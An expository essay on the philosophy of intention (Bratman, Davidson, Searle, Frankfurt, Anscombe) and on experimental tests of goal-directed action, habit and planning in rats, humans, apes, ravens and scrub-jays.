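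A robot cat could wait at an empty mousehole without needing a representation of a mouse. A smell would make it crouch, a movement would make it pounce, and a timer would eventually send it away. A thermostat is even simpler, with one connection between sensing and acting. Okasha gives an example from nature, the hunting spider *Portia*, which makes detours round obstacles even when it has to lose sight of its prey. On the account Okasha follows, the spider decides which way to move at each moment by whether horizontal lines are in view, although it appears to scan the ground and plan a route.

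Brooks's robots show that a machine can complete a task in several stages without a central model, so an observer can't infer one from the performance. But collecting cans is Herbert's goal only in a weak sense, because people would have to redesign parts of the robot to make it collect newspapers instead, whereas program B needs only a new target square. Brooks must also concede that some tasks depend on things the robot cannot currently sense. Maja Matarić, working in his laboratory, built a robot called Toto that stored a map of landmarks and used it to find its way back to them. She spread the map across many small units, so Toto still had no central model, but it did represent places beyond the range of its sensors.

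## What intention requires besides a represented end

Program B uses its record of the target square to choose steps that lead there. People represent many outcomes they do not intend. The traveller hopes for sunshine at the wedding and expects the early flight to tire her, but she does not choose her steps to bring about either.

Philosophers have found harder cases, in which a person weighs an outcome carefully before acting and still does not intend it. She may even want an outcome, know how to bring it about, and bring it about because she wants it, without intending to.

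### Two bombers

Bratman compares two pilots in a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Both want to help win a war by dropping bombs that weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorise the population by killing the children. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried a great deal about their deaths but decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both pilots represent the children's deaths, but Terror Bomber intends them as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber only expects them as a side effect. According to the principle of double effect, this difference can make the second bombing permissible even though the first is not. Bratman was more interested in what distinguishes intending the deaths from merely expecting them.

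In *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994), Bratman says that a planner's intentions pose problems about how to carry them out, rule out conflicting options, and guide conduct when the time comes. We can use these roles to test whether each bomber intends the children's deaths. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they are in class, while Strategic Bomber has no such problem. If a colleague suggests dropping leaflets first so that families leave the town, Terror Bomber has to refuse, but Strategic Bomber can agree as long as the warning doesn't help the enemy protect the plant. If the bombs miss the school, Terror Bomber has a reason to fly round again, while Strategic Bomber will probably be relieved.

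Bratman uses a milder example from Gilbert Harman to make the last point. A driver squeezes into a tight parking space, knowing that she will scratch the car beside it. If she happens to miss the other car, she won't go back and scratch it. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* states the test more briefly. A woman who foresees that her action will kill someone does not intend the death if her action would not have failed if nobody had died.

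But Strategic Bomber weighed the deaths and chose the bombing with them included, so he might seem to intend everything he chose. Harman answers that the bomber's decision does not cover the side effects. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, objects that a decision should be the conclusion of deliberation, and this deliberation did cover them. Bratman instead accepts that the bomber chose the deaths along with the bombing, but denies that people intend everything they choose. This seems the better answer, because the choice settled that he would accept the deaths but gave him nothing further to do about them.

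It is also hard to know how finely to divide an intention. Jonathan Bennett argued that even Terror Bomber need not intend any deaths, because the enemy will lose heart as long as the civilians look dead. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that the pilot still has to make them look dead somehow, and he has chosen to do so by killing them. Mark Johnston devised a case that avoids this reply. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. The attackers need the explosions, but the deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender.

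The test of the three roles implies that these attackers do not intend the deaths, since they would be just as satisfied if everyone had secretly left the city. Many people will find that hard to accept. Delaney builds on Philippa Foot's suggestion that some effects are too close to the chosen means to count as merely foreseen. For example, if two safe-crackers trapped in a vault decide to dismember a man who is blocking their air supply, they can't claim they only foresaw his death. But Delaney admits that nobody has found a precise standard of closeness. He also warns against "backsolving", or deciding first whether an act was wrong and then describing the intention to fit. The warning is sound, because attackers can be gravely guilty of deaths they did not intend.

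### The climber's grip

The two pilots differ in what they plan to achieve. In Donald Davidson's example of a climber, the problem is how the agent's reasons cause her hand to move. She is holding her partner on a rope. She is exhausted, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves her that her grip loosens and he falls. She does not let go intentionally, even though, as *On deviant causal chains* points out, her belief and desire both cause the loosening and make sense of it.

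Davidson's theory of 1963 explained acting with an intention by the desire and belief that cause the action. The theory works well for the pilots, because Strategic Bomber's desire to destroy the plant explains what he does, without any desire for anyone's death. For the climber, however, Davidson had to add that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way", and he doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way was. Brewer says that the climber has a reason for letting go, but that it is not why she lets go, which describes the difference correctly but does not explain it.

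Philosophers call the problem *deviant causation*. Some cases are fairly easy. Suppose a hunter shoots at a duck and misses, but the noise dislodges a rock that kills it. He did not kill the duck intentionally, and we can explain why by comparing what happened with what he planned. The climber's case is harder because people normally open their hands without doing anything else first, so there are no intermediate steps to compare with a plan.

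The climber may not have made up her mind. By 1978 Davidson thought of an intention as "an all-out, unconditional judgement that the action is desirable". She saw that letting go would be desirable in one respect, but may never have judged it desirable overall. This account works less well for the pilots, because Strategic Bomber has judged the bombing desirable overall, taking the deaths into account.

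Bratman objected that people can choose between two options when they think neither is better. If the all-out judgement is that the chosen option is better than every other, they could not choose. If it is only that no other option is better, they could intend both, even knowing that they can't do both. People also act against their own judgement, as smokers do when they conclude that they should quit and then light another cigarette. Davidson replied that such a smoker judges quitting better in light of everything he has considered, but does not judge it better unconditionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention* reports that few philosophers found this convincing.

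Making up one's mind does not rule out deviant causation either. Suppose a thief decides to shake as a signal to his partner, and this intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. He intended to shake and his intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally.

John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) makes the causal connection part of the intention itself. Searle distinguishes a prior intention, formed before acting, from an *intention in action*, which a person has while acting and which represents itself as causing the movement. If a woman means to raise her arm and a friend lifts it for her, her intention has not succeeded, because it did not cause her arm to go up. Strategic Bomber does not intend the deaths, because they are not part of what would make his intention succeed. The climber had no intention in action, and the thief's nerves may have taken over before he had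 one. But suppose the thief deliberately begins to shake his hand, and this makes him so nervous that a tremor takes over. His intention in action has then caused the shaking, though still by the wrong route. To exclude this case, Searle needs the intention to keep controlling the movement.

Harry Frankfurt's account centres on control. He distinguished what a person does from what happens to her by whether she guides the movement while it is going on, not by its earlier causes. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the wheel or the brake, but she is guiding the car if she is ready to correct it. The climber did not guide her fingers as they slipped, and if the rope had caught on her glove she would not have shaken it free. The thief does not guide his shaking either, since he cannot stop it even after his partner has seen the signal.

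Guidance is too common in nature to be sufficient for intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of action reports Frankfurt's view that a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and places this purposeful activity on a lower level than intentional action. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions, which is a fair question, since some spiders make long detours to reach their prey. Frankfurt also has to explain whose guidance counts, because a mechanism in the eye adjusts a person's pupils to the light without her doing it. His account explains well what went wrong with the climber, but it does not explain which results of a guided action the agent intends, since Strategic Bomber guides his whole attack.

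Bratman adds that a state can represent a movement and guide it without being an intention. Opening a window may require something in the brain that represents the arm's movement, starts it and corrects it. He compares this with seeing a stick partly under water, where the viewer has a visual representation of a bent stick but does not believe the stick is bent, because she knows how water affects its appearance. Similarly, a man who thinks his arm is paralysed may try to raise it, and something in him may represent and direct the movement, although he is not planning on the arm going up. In Bratman's view, such a state is an intention only if it plays the role in planning that intentions play. He allows that animals that do not plan, perhaps including cats, may act purposively on beliefs and desires alone.

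### Playing for two targets

Bratman uses a series of video game examples to argue against the *Simple View*, the seemingly obvious idea that people intend whatever they do intentionally. He counts Searle among its supporters.

In the first of three cases, a skilled player steers a missile towards a target in a difficult video game. She doubts that she will succeed, but she hits the target in the way she was trying to, so she hits it intentionally. In the second, she plays two such games at once, one with each hand. She hits target 1 and misses target 2, and the hit is still intentional. In the third, the games are linked so that both shut down if she is about to hit both targets. She knows this, and she knows that hitting either target wins a prize. If each hand has an independent one-in-five chance of hitting its target, she has a 32 per cent chance of a prize if she plays both games and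 a 20 per cent chance if she plays one. She plays both and hits target 1.

On the Simple View, she must have intended to hit target 1. She was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so she must have intended to hit that too. But she knows these two intentions cannot both succeed, so having both would break Bratman's consistency requirement. The Simple View therefore implies that she was irrational, even though playing both games was a sensible way to get a prize. Bratman concludes that she did not intend to hit either target. She may have intended to try for each target, and in carrying out that intention she hit target 1 intentionally.

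A defender of the Simple View could say that she intentionally hit one of the two targets, but not target 1 in particular. Bratman thinks this would be right if she had fired a single gun at a pair of targets close together. In his example, she steers each missile by watching its target, and she stops trying for target 1 because she sees that she has hit it.

Hugh McCann objects that Bratman must recognise too many states that resemble intentions. Bratman admits that the player aims her missile "with the intention" of hitting target 1, yet denies that she intends to hit it. One alternative is to treat consistency as a requirement that good reasons can outweigh, so that the player may reasonably intend to hit both targets. Another is to say that intentions, like beliefs, come in degrees.

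The disagreement is partly about what "intention" should mean. If it means whatever guides a person's efforts, the player intends to hit each target. If it means something she can build further plans on, she intends to hit neither, because she can't sensibly plan her evening around hitting target 1 and also around hitting target 2. Bratman's argument is strong for intentions in this second, planning sense.

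On Bratman's view, a person can also bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. In another of his examples, a man runs a marathon knowing, and thinking as he runs, that he is wearing down his sneakers, a family heirloom. Bratman says that he wears them down intentionally but does not intend to, since he would take no extra steps to make sure of it. On this view, Strategic Bomber may kill the children intentionally without intending to kill them. Bratman suggests that when we call an action intentional we are partly concerned with responsibility, whereas what someone intends is a fact about her mind.

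### Anscombe's question

Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. She did not think that an inner state makes an action intentional by causing it. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer to the question, so idle drumming of the fingers can be intentional. The question does not apply if the person didn't know what she was doing, found out only by observing herself, or can mention only what made her do it. The climber could say she let go because the thought had frightened her, but that is a cause of her letting go, not a reason she had for doing it.

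Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the water. He is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the people who live there. Each answer to the question "Why?" describes the same action in wider terms. Anscombe argued that someone reasoning from the end to the means goes through the same descriptions in reverse. To poison the household he must fill the cistern, to fill it he must work the pump, and to work the pump he must move his arm.

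The man need not have gone through this reasoning in his head. He may have pumped water for years and be thinking about his lunch. Anscombe held that when we set out practical reasoning, we describe an order in the action itself rather than an earlier mental event. The man moves his arm to work the pump, and works the pump to fill the cistern. Finding no train of thought before the pumping would therefore not show that the pumping was unintentional.

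The man also knows what he is doing *without observation*. He may check that the water is flowing, but he does not infer from watching his arm that he is filling the cistern. Anscombe's shopping lists illustrate both this and direction of fit. The detective has to look at what the shopper buys to write his list, whereas the shopper's list does not depend on looking in the basket. Anscombe thought that people's knowledge of their own intentional actions is like the shopper's list. She called this knowledge *practical knowledge* and described it as "the cause of what it understands". On a common reading, she meant that it makes the action the kind of action it is, not that it sets the arm moving.

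Now suppose the man has no wish to hurt anyone, and keeps pumping after he learns about the poison only because someone is paying him. When asked why he is poisoning the household, he says he doesn't care about that and just wants his money. Anscombe denied that he poisons them intentionally in this case. Harman and Bratman would say that he does, although he doesn't intend to. All three agree that he isn't aiming at the poisoning. On either view, Strategic Bomber isn't aiming at the deaths either.

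Davidson's 1963 paper raised a difficulty for accounts that leave out causes. Suppose the man wants his pay and also hates the household. Either reason would make sense of his pumping, but he may be pumping only for the pay. Davidson thought the difference must be that only his desire for the pay causes the pumping. Anscombe's followers can reply that doing one thing in order to do another is a basic pattern that needs no causal explanation. But they then take for granted the connection between means and end that Davidson was trying to explain, while causal theorists have yet to explain what went wrong with the climber.

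Mistakes are also awkward for Anscombe's followers who treat intending as already being on the way to acting. Suppose a woman means to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. She can no longer do so, and it is hard to say what makes the shortest route her aim other than an intention in her mind. *Disjunctivism about Intending* offers another way to do without such a state. It proposes that someone acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or trying and failing to do it, and that the two cases share no state of intention.

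### The carbon copier

Davidson also attacked the claim that people know what they are doing intentionally. In his example, a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes doubts that he is pressing hard enough for the marks to reach the last sheet. If they do reach it, he is making ten copies intentionally, although he does not know that he is.

One reply is that he intends only to try, and knows that he is trying. But if the tenth sheet is blank, he has tried and not done what he set out to do, which suggests that he intended more than to try.

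Michael Thompson replies that "he is making ten copies" can be true before he has succeeded, just as "she is crossing the road" can be true of someone who never reaches the other side. The copier knows that he is making ten copies, even if he isn't sure that they are coming through the first time. This reply works well if he can check the sheets and write over the faint ones, but it is less convincing if he has only one chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention* gives a harder case, in which someone recovering from paralysis tries to clench a fist behind her back under anaesthetic. She may succeed without believing that her hand is moving.

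Another reply weakens the claim. Forming an intention may make a person more confident that she will act, without making her certain. This weaker claim also fits Bratman's example of a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows he is absent-minded and may ride straight past.

Anscombe's claim faces a further objection from Paul Grice. If forming an intention includes coming to believe that one will act, and one lacks sufficient evidence for that belief beforehand, then deciding looks like "licensed wishful thinking". Some philosophers answer that knowing how to do something entitles a person to believe they will do it. This answer fits the man at the pump better than the copier, who doesn't know whether he can make ten copies at once.

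The copier is a good counterexample to the view that people must know they are succeeding, but less of a problem for the view that they must know what they are trying to achieve. If he did not know there was carbon paper under his page, he would still produce ten copies, but not intentionally.

### The accounts and the cases

| Account | Strategic Bomber and the deaths | The climber | The linked video games | The carbon copier |
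|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (1963): a desire and belief cause the action in the right way | Not intended, because no desire for the deaths explains the bombing | Excluded only by the unexplained phrase "in the right way" | The player can want to hit each target, since desires may conflict | Intentional, and he need not know that he is succeeding |
| Davidson (1978): an all-out judgement in favour of the action | Unclear, because he judged the bombing best with the deaths included | Excluded if she reached no verdict, but the nervous thief remains a problem | May allow her to intend both hits, although she knows that she cannot make both | He can intend the copies, since he does not think them impossible |
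| Searle: an intention that represents itself as causing the movement | Not intended, because his intention can succeed without them | Excluded, because she had no intention in action | She must intend both hits if the Simple View is right | Intentional if his intention causes the copies |
| Frankfurt: guidance during the movement | Does not settle what he intends | Excluded, because she did not guide her fingers | She guides each missile, which leaves open what she intends | He guides his writing, whether or not he knows the result |
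| Bratman: commitment within a plan | Not intended, because the deaths play none of the three roles, though he may bring them about intentionally | She had no plan to let go, but a nervous planner would still need the right causal route | She hits target 1 intentionally while intending only to try for each | Intentional, and he need not believe that he will succeed |
| Anscombe: the question "Why?" and knowledge without observation | Not intentional, because he has no reason for killing the children | Not intentional, because she can give a cause but no reason | "To win the prize" answers "Why?" for each hand | A counterexample, unless knowing that he is engaged in making the copies is enough |

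## Tests with rats, birds and apes

A rat cannot answer Anscombe's question "Why?", so an investigator has to find out its reasons by changing them and observing what it does. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, restate a proposal for doing this that they first made in 1990. They hold that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it depends on a belief that the action causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome, and that the two combine rationally. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

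Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. If it presses because it wants pellets and believes that pressing produces them, it should press less once it stops wanting them or once pressing stops producing them. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria therefore require an experimenter to change either the outcome's value to the animal or whether the action produces it, whereas Fabre disturbed a step in the middle of the wasp's sequence when he moved her cricket.

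### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats work for a food because they want it. They gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another that arrived whether or not they pressed. Then they used illness to put some of the rats off the earned food and the others off the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which now produced nothing, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. General queasiness cannot explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within a session.

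*Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes a modern version of this outcome devaluation test, in which each rat works for both pellets and a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. On one day of each two-day cycle, the rat spends 15 minutes with one food and is then injected with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. On the other day, it gets the other food and then a harmless salt injection. After five cycles, half the rats have an aversion to the pellets and half to the solution.

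The lever must deliver no food during the test. If it still delivered pellets, a rat could taste one and learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. It would then press less even if it had expected nothing in particular beforehand. Rats also press less over time when no food comes, but this happens in both groups, so a difference between the groups must come from what they had learned earlier.

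Suppose pressing a lever yields food with probability 0.8 and the food is worth 1. One learner keeps a cached value for pressing and adjusts it towards the reward each press brings, so the value settles at about 0.8. Another stores the food's probability and worth separately and multiplies them when it has to choose, which gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 as well. If illness then makes the food worthless while the lever is out of reach, the second learner's computed value drops to 0.8 × 0 = 0 at once. The first learner's cached value is still about 0.8, because it changes only when the learner presses.

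If the experimenter left the food in place during the test, the cached value would fall towards the reward now received, which is 0. If each press moved it a fifth of the way there, it would drop to 0.64 after one press and below 0.09 after ten, so both learners would soon stop pressing.

### When practice turns into habit

In 1982 Adams reported that extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever for a food they no longer liked. Psychologists call this a *habit*: the lever and its surroundings trigger the pressing, whether or not the rat still likes the food. A cached value would produce this pattern. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite Adams's result but note contrary evidence from Colwill and Triola (2002). *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many studies have found no habit even after extensive training, including a classic one in which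 rats performed two actions for two different foods.

In 1985 Dickinson argued that an animal begins to act from habit when it no longer experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A well-trained rat presses a lever at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it stops. The amount of practice may not be what matters, though, because even a short period of training can produce a habit if the rate of pressing makes little difference to the rate of reward. *A theory of actions and habits* (Perez and Dickinson, 2020) turns this idea into a model in which the correlation between the two rates determines how goal-directed behaviour is.

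Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) found something similar in three- and four-year-olds. Some children could choose between two actions that played different video clips, while others had only one action available at a time. The experimenters matched how often the two groups performed each action. The children then watched one clip until they were bored with it. Afterward, those who had been able to choose preferred the action that played the other clip, while the rest performed both actions equally often. Having a choice may have kept the children aware of what each action did.

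Habits have been harder to produce in human adults. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, 16 of them for one day and 15 for three, and then let them eat their fill of one snack. Those trained for three days were more inclined to keep pressing for that snack. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce a habit through longer training, including two that copied Tricomi's task.

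In one of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Thirty-six had six training trials and 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Students with the longer training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. However, 99 trials is little practice compared with years of locking the same front door, and someone who has just heard that a shock is impossible has good reason to think before pressing.

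Time to think seems to matter. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four responses went with which picture or symbol, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then swapped two of the responses. People with more practice made more errors of habit, but only when they had to respond quickly. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key began to reduce people's chance of reward. Those who had trained for three days slowed down just as much as those with less practice.

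Two newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game and found that sensitivity to devaluation declined with longer training. However, the most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports an effect of heavy training within about an hour, but its first experiment excluded about half of the participants and a revised version excluded about 30 per cent. Nobody has yet compared its results with people's habits in daily life.

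Practice probably does build habits in people, but they often override them when they have time. If so, a person with a strong habit can still pass a devaluation test. Failing one is just as hard to interpret. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people with compulsive disorders may fail because their goal-directed control is weak, not because their habits are unusually strong.

### Testing the belief

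A drop in pressing after devaluation is good evidence that the food's value matters to the rat, but weaker evidence that the rat believes pressing produces the food. Animals also approach and touch things that merely signal food, and *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reports that these reactions decline when the food loses its value, even after extensive training. A rat might therefore paw at the lever because it has become a sign of pellets. An experimenter can guard against this by having rats push a single rod left for one food and right for another, since the rod is then an equally good sign of both.

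Another approach is to reverse the connection between action and outcome. On an *omission schedule*, the animal gets food only if it withholds the action. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food and pecked at it whenever it appeared. Then each peck cancelled the food. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food therefore followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

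Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal in this position might simply have a mistaken belief that was rewarded often enough to persist. Chicks that should have backed away from a food bowl, for example, still got food about 30 per cent of the time. But the pigeon started pecking again after trials on which it had got food by not pecking. Those trials should have weakened any belief that pecking produced food, so the pecking is hard to explain as a rational result of that belief.

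Allen and Bekoff also complained that the 1990 tests paid too little attention to an animal's evolution and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson reply that natural selection makes unthinking behaviour look rational in the situations for which it evolved, so experimenters need unusual situations in which acting on a reflex and acting on a belief would lead to different results. They admit that failures in such situations can mislead. For example, switching rats from hunger to thirst affects how hard they work for sugar water only if they have previously had both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this could wrongly conclude from unchanged behaviour that the rats had no desire for the drink.

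Heyes and Dickinson offer reasonable conditions for saying that an animal acts on a belief and a desire. Bratman would say that an animal that meets them may still have no intentions, because it can act this way without having decided anything in advance. Pressing a lever also requires the animal to look only one step ahead.

### Changing the reward and changing the route

Suppose a person learns that the left-hand door of a building leads to a red room and then to a chest holding ten coins. The right-hand door leads to a blue room and then to a second chest, which holds one. Someone then puts her in the coloured rooms without taking her through the outer doors. In one version, she finds that the first chest now holds one coin and the second holds ten. In the other, the chests' contents are unchanged, but the red room now leads to the second chest and the blue room to the first. In both versions,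 she should now choose the right-hand door.

A learner with a cached value for each outer door will go left in both versions, since it has not used either door since the change. A learner with a map can work forward from each door and choose correctly in both. Between the two is a method called the *successor representation*, which stores how often the learner can expect to visit each later place from where it is now. It calculates the value of a place as follows:

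`V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)`

Here s is the present place and s′ is any place that might follow. M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits usually counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* traces the formula to work by Dayan. *Reward Bases* says that a learner that has stored M can recalculate every value as soon as the rewards change. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that a learner can acquire M from experience by the same kind of gradual adjustment that produces a cached value.

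If distant rewards count in full, the three learners value the doors like this:

| What the learner stores | At first | After the coins change places | After the routes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cached value for each door | Left 10, right 1 | Left 10, right 1: wrong door | Left 10, right 1: wrong door |
| Expected visits to later places | Left 10, right 1 | Left 1, right 10: correct door | Left 10, right 1: wrong door |
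| A map of which place leads to which | Left 10, right 1 | Left 1, right 10: correct door | Left 1, right 10: correct door |

The successor learner fails when the routes change because its entry for the left-hand door still predicts a visit to the first chest. It discovers the mistake only by going through the door again. It does as well as a planner on the lever, though, because it stores an expectation of 0.8 pellets per press, multiplies this by the new value of a pellet and gets 0. Outcome devaluation can therefore rule out a cached value without establishing that the animal works out a route.

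*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* sets out a task with the same structure, using two sequences of three items, each followed by a reward. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) had used this kind of comparison with people. Participants changed their preferences after both kinds of change, but more successfully when the rewards had changed than when the routes had. A pure successor learner should have failed to adjust when the routes changed, whereas a perfect map-user should have adjusted equally well to both changes. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine the two methods.

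Other mechanisms could produce the same imbalance. A person might have a map but update its routes more slowly than its rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares the choices of 130 low-risk drinkers with those of several simulated learners, including a map-user with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and only 0.3 for routes. A successor learner might also correct its predictions by replaying remembered journeys while resting. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* examined this kind of replay in 24 people, though in a task where only the later part of the sequence changed. The route test is still better than devaluation alone at detecting a learner that relies on old predictions.

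### Saving a tool for later

In these experiments the reward is seldom more than a few moments away. To find out whether animals prepare for a more distant need, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested orangutans and bonobos with tools. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the procedure. The apes first learned to get a reward from an apparatus by inserting a tube, or to reach a bottle with a hook. Then, while the apparatus was out of reach, they chose between the useful tool and three useless objects. They left the room, and the experimenters removed the objects left behind. An hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment, the apes came back and could use the tool if they had brought it. They chose the useful tool more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance.

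Mulcahy and Call also tested whether the apes just liked carrying an object that had brought them food. They gave apes that had not taken part in the earlier tests a reward for bringing back the hook, but no chance to use it. These apes brought it back on only two of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call inferred that the other apes had been planning to use their tools. Lind replies that the connection between picking up the hook and getting the reward was less clear in this control, and that the delay would make that connection harder to learn. He finds the result hard to interpret either way.

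Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) ran similar tests with ravens, which do not normally use tools or trade. The birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to give a bottle cap to a person, each of which earned them a good piece of food. They also spent five minutes with other objects, which earned them nothing. When they later had to choose, the ravens usually took the stone or the cap, although they could not use it for 15 minutes, or for 17 hours in one experiment. They mostly did so even when a small piece of food was among the options. Their choices seem to show both foresight and self-control.

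Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017) objected that ordinary learning from rewards could explain the ravens' choices. Osvath and Kabadayi replied in 2018 that ravens do plan flexibly. On their definition, an animal plans flexibly if it decides about a future that it cannot currently perceive, in a kind of task for which it has no special predisposition.

Lind tested the objection with a simulation. His simulated animals do not imagine the future. They learn a score v for each action in the presence of each object, and a value w for the object itself:

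`Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]`

`Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]`

S is what the animal perceives, B is what it does and S′ is what it perceives next. The symbol Δ means "change in", α is the learning rate, and u is a value fixed by the animal's biology, such as the value of food. The w terms allow value to spread backwards from the food. In Lind's example, a dog gets food for lifting its paw on the command "shake". The command becomes rewarding in itself, so the dog also learns to do things that lead to hearing it. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*.

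In the ravens' case, the food makes the sight of the waiting person valuable, which makes the bottle cap valuable. Lind set the value of the food at 6, the learning rate at 0.2 and the starting score of every action at 1. After the first successful trade, the value of seeing the person rises from 0 to 1.2, while that of the cap is still 0. The cap reaches 0.24 after the second trade, and by the end of the 35 training trades the score for taking it is almost 6. Lind assumed that the birds had five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects, which would lower the score for taking one of them from 1 to about 0.33.

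If we ignore Lind's small penalty for acting and assume every training trade succeeds, a bird that must take one of the four objects picks the cap about 99 per cent of the time under his rule for turning scores into choices. The stone's score reaches only about 3.1 after the minimum of eight training trials, but the bird would still take the stone about 85 per cent of the time. The simulation also explains the apparent self-control. Lind gave the small piece of food a value of 2, so a well-trained bird prefers the cap without resisting temptation.

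Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of each study. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had, probably because the ravens had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed conditioned reinforcement, the animals no longer learned to take the tools, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food instead.

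The simulation underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone. It also underestimated how much their performance with the cap fell when small rewards first appeared. The worst fit was the apes' control experiment, where the simulated apes brought back the hook more often than the real ones. Lind also had to guess what the animals had learned before the studies began. He concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning as a full explanation of the two studies, but this is enough to undermine the claim that the choices demonstrated planning.

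Lind's simulated animals satisfy Osvath and Kabadayi's definition, since they choose objects that will be useful later even though the food is out of sight when they choose. This suggests that the definition is too broad. The simulated raven takes the cap because the cap has a high score, and the score doesn't specify which food will follow or how the cap will help to get it.

Repeating the experiments does not remove the difficulty. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans could keep an object and trade it for food after a considerable delay, but it acknowledges that the apes may have chosen the object only because they had so often been rewarded for it. An earlier study by Dufour and Sterck had found that chimpanzees could not do this, and Bourjade and colleagues (2014) reported success in bonobos and orangutans but not in chimpanzees.

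### Breakfast for scrub-jays

Western scrub-jays hide food and recover it later, so experimenters can study how they prepare for the future without teaching them to use tools. Raby and colleagues (2007) let jays spend some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they got none. One evening the birds unexpectedly had a chance to store food in either room, and they put more in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, each room supplied a different food in the morning, and the jays tended to store each food in the room that lacked it.

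This rules out some of the alternative explanations that apply to the tool studies. The jays had never earned a reward for storing food in these rooms, so a cached value could not explain their choice. They might still tend to store food wherever they have gone hungry, and to spread each kind of food across different places. Either tendency could have evolved because it helped jays survive, without any bird considering the next morning. The tendency to spread food would also explain the second experiment.

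Lind accepts that his current model cannot explain experiments with specialist food-storers, because it does not distinguish the motivation to eat from the motivation to store. He thinks inherited specialisations probably play a large part. The jays' behaviour therefore still lacks a detailed associative explanation, but if it comes from a specialised tendency, it is weak evidence that jays could plan something unrelated to food. The tendency may be what Mayr called an open program, one that can take in information, in this case about which room is which.

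### Separating a plan from a learned order

The ravens' experiment would be more informative if the experimenters changed the value of the food before the birds chose. Suppose a stone can be exchanged for meat and a bottle cap for egg, and a raven has had equal success with both. The experimenters then feed it meat until it wants no more, with neither object in sight, and offer it the stone and the cap. Lind's simulated raven would have no reason to switch to the cap, because eating the meat has not changed either object's score. A raven that chooses an object for the food it will bring should prefer the cap. The first choice is the most informative, and the bird should get no reward until the test is over, since it could otherwise learn during the test which object to choose.

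A successor learner could also pass that test. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to change the route too. For example, the raven could see, without handling either object, that the person who used to take caps now takes stones and gives egg in return. The raven would have to combine this with its current preference for egg and take a stone, although stones had previously brought it only meat. Comparison birds that saw an equally unfamiliar scene with no change in the trade would help rule out simple curiosity about stones.

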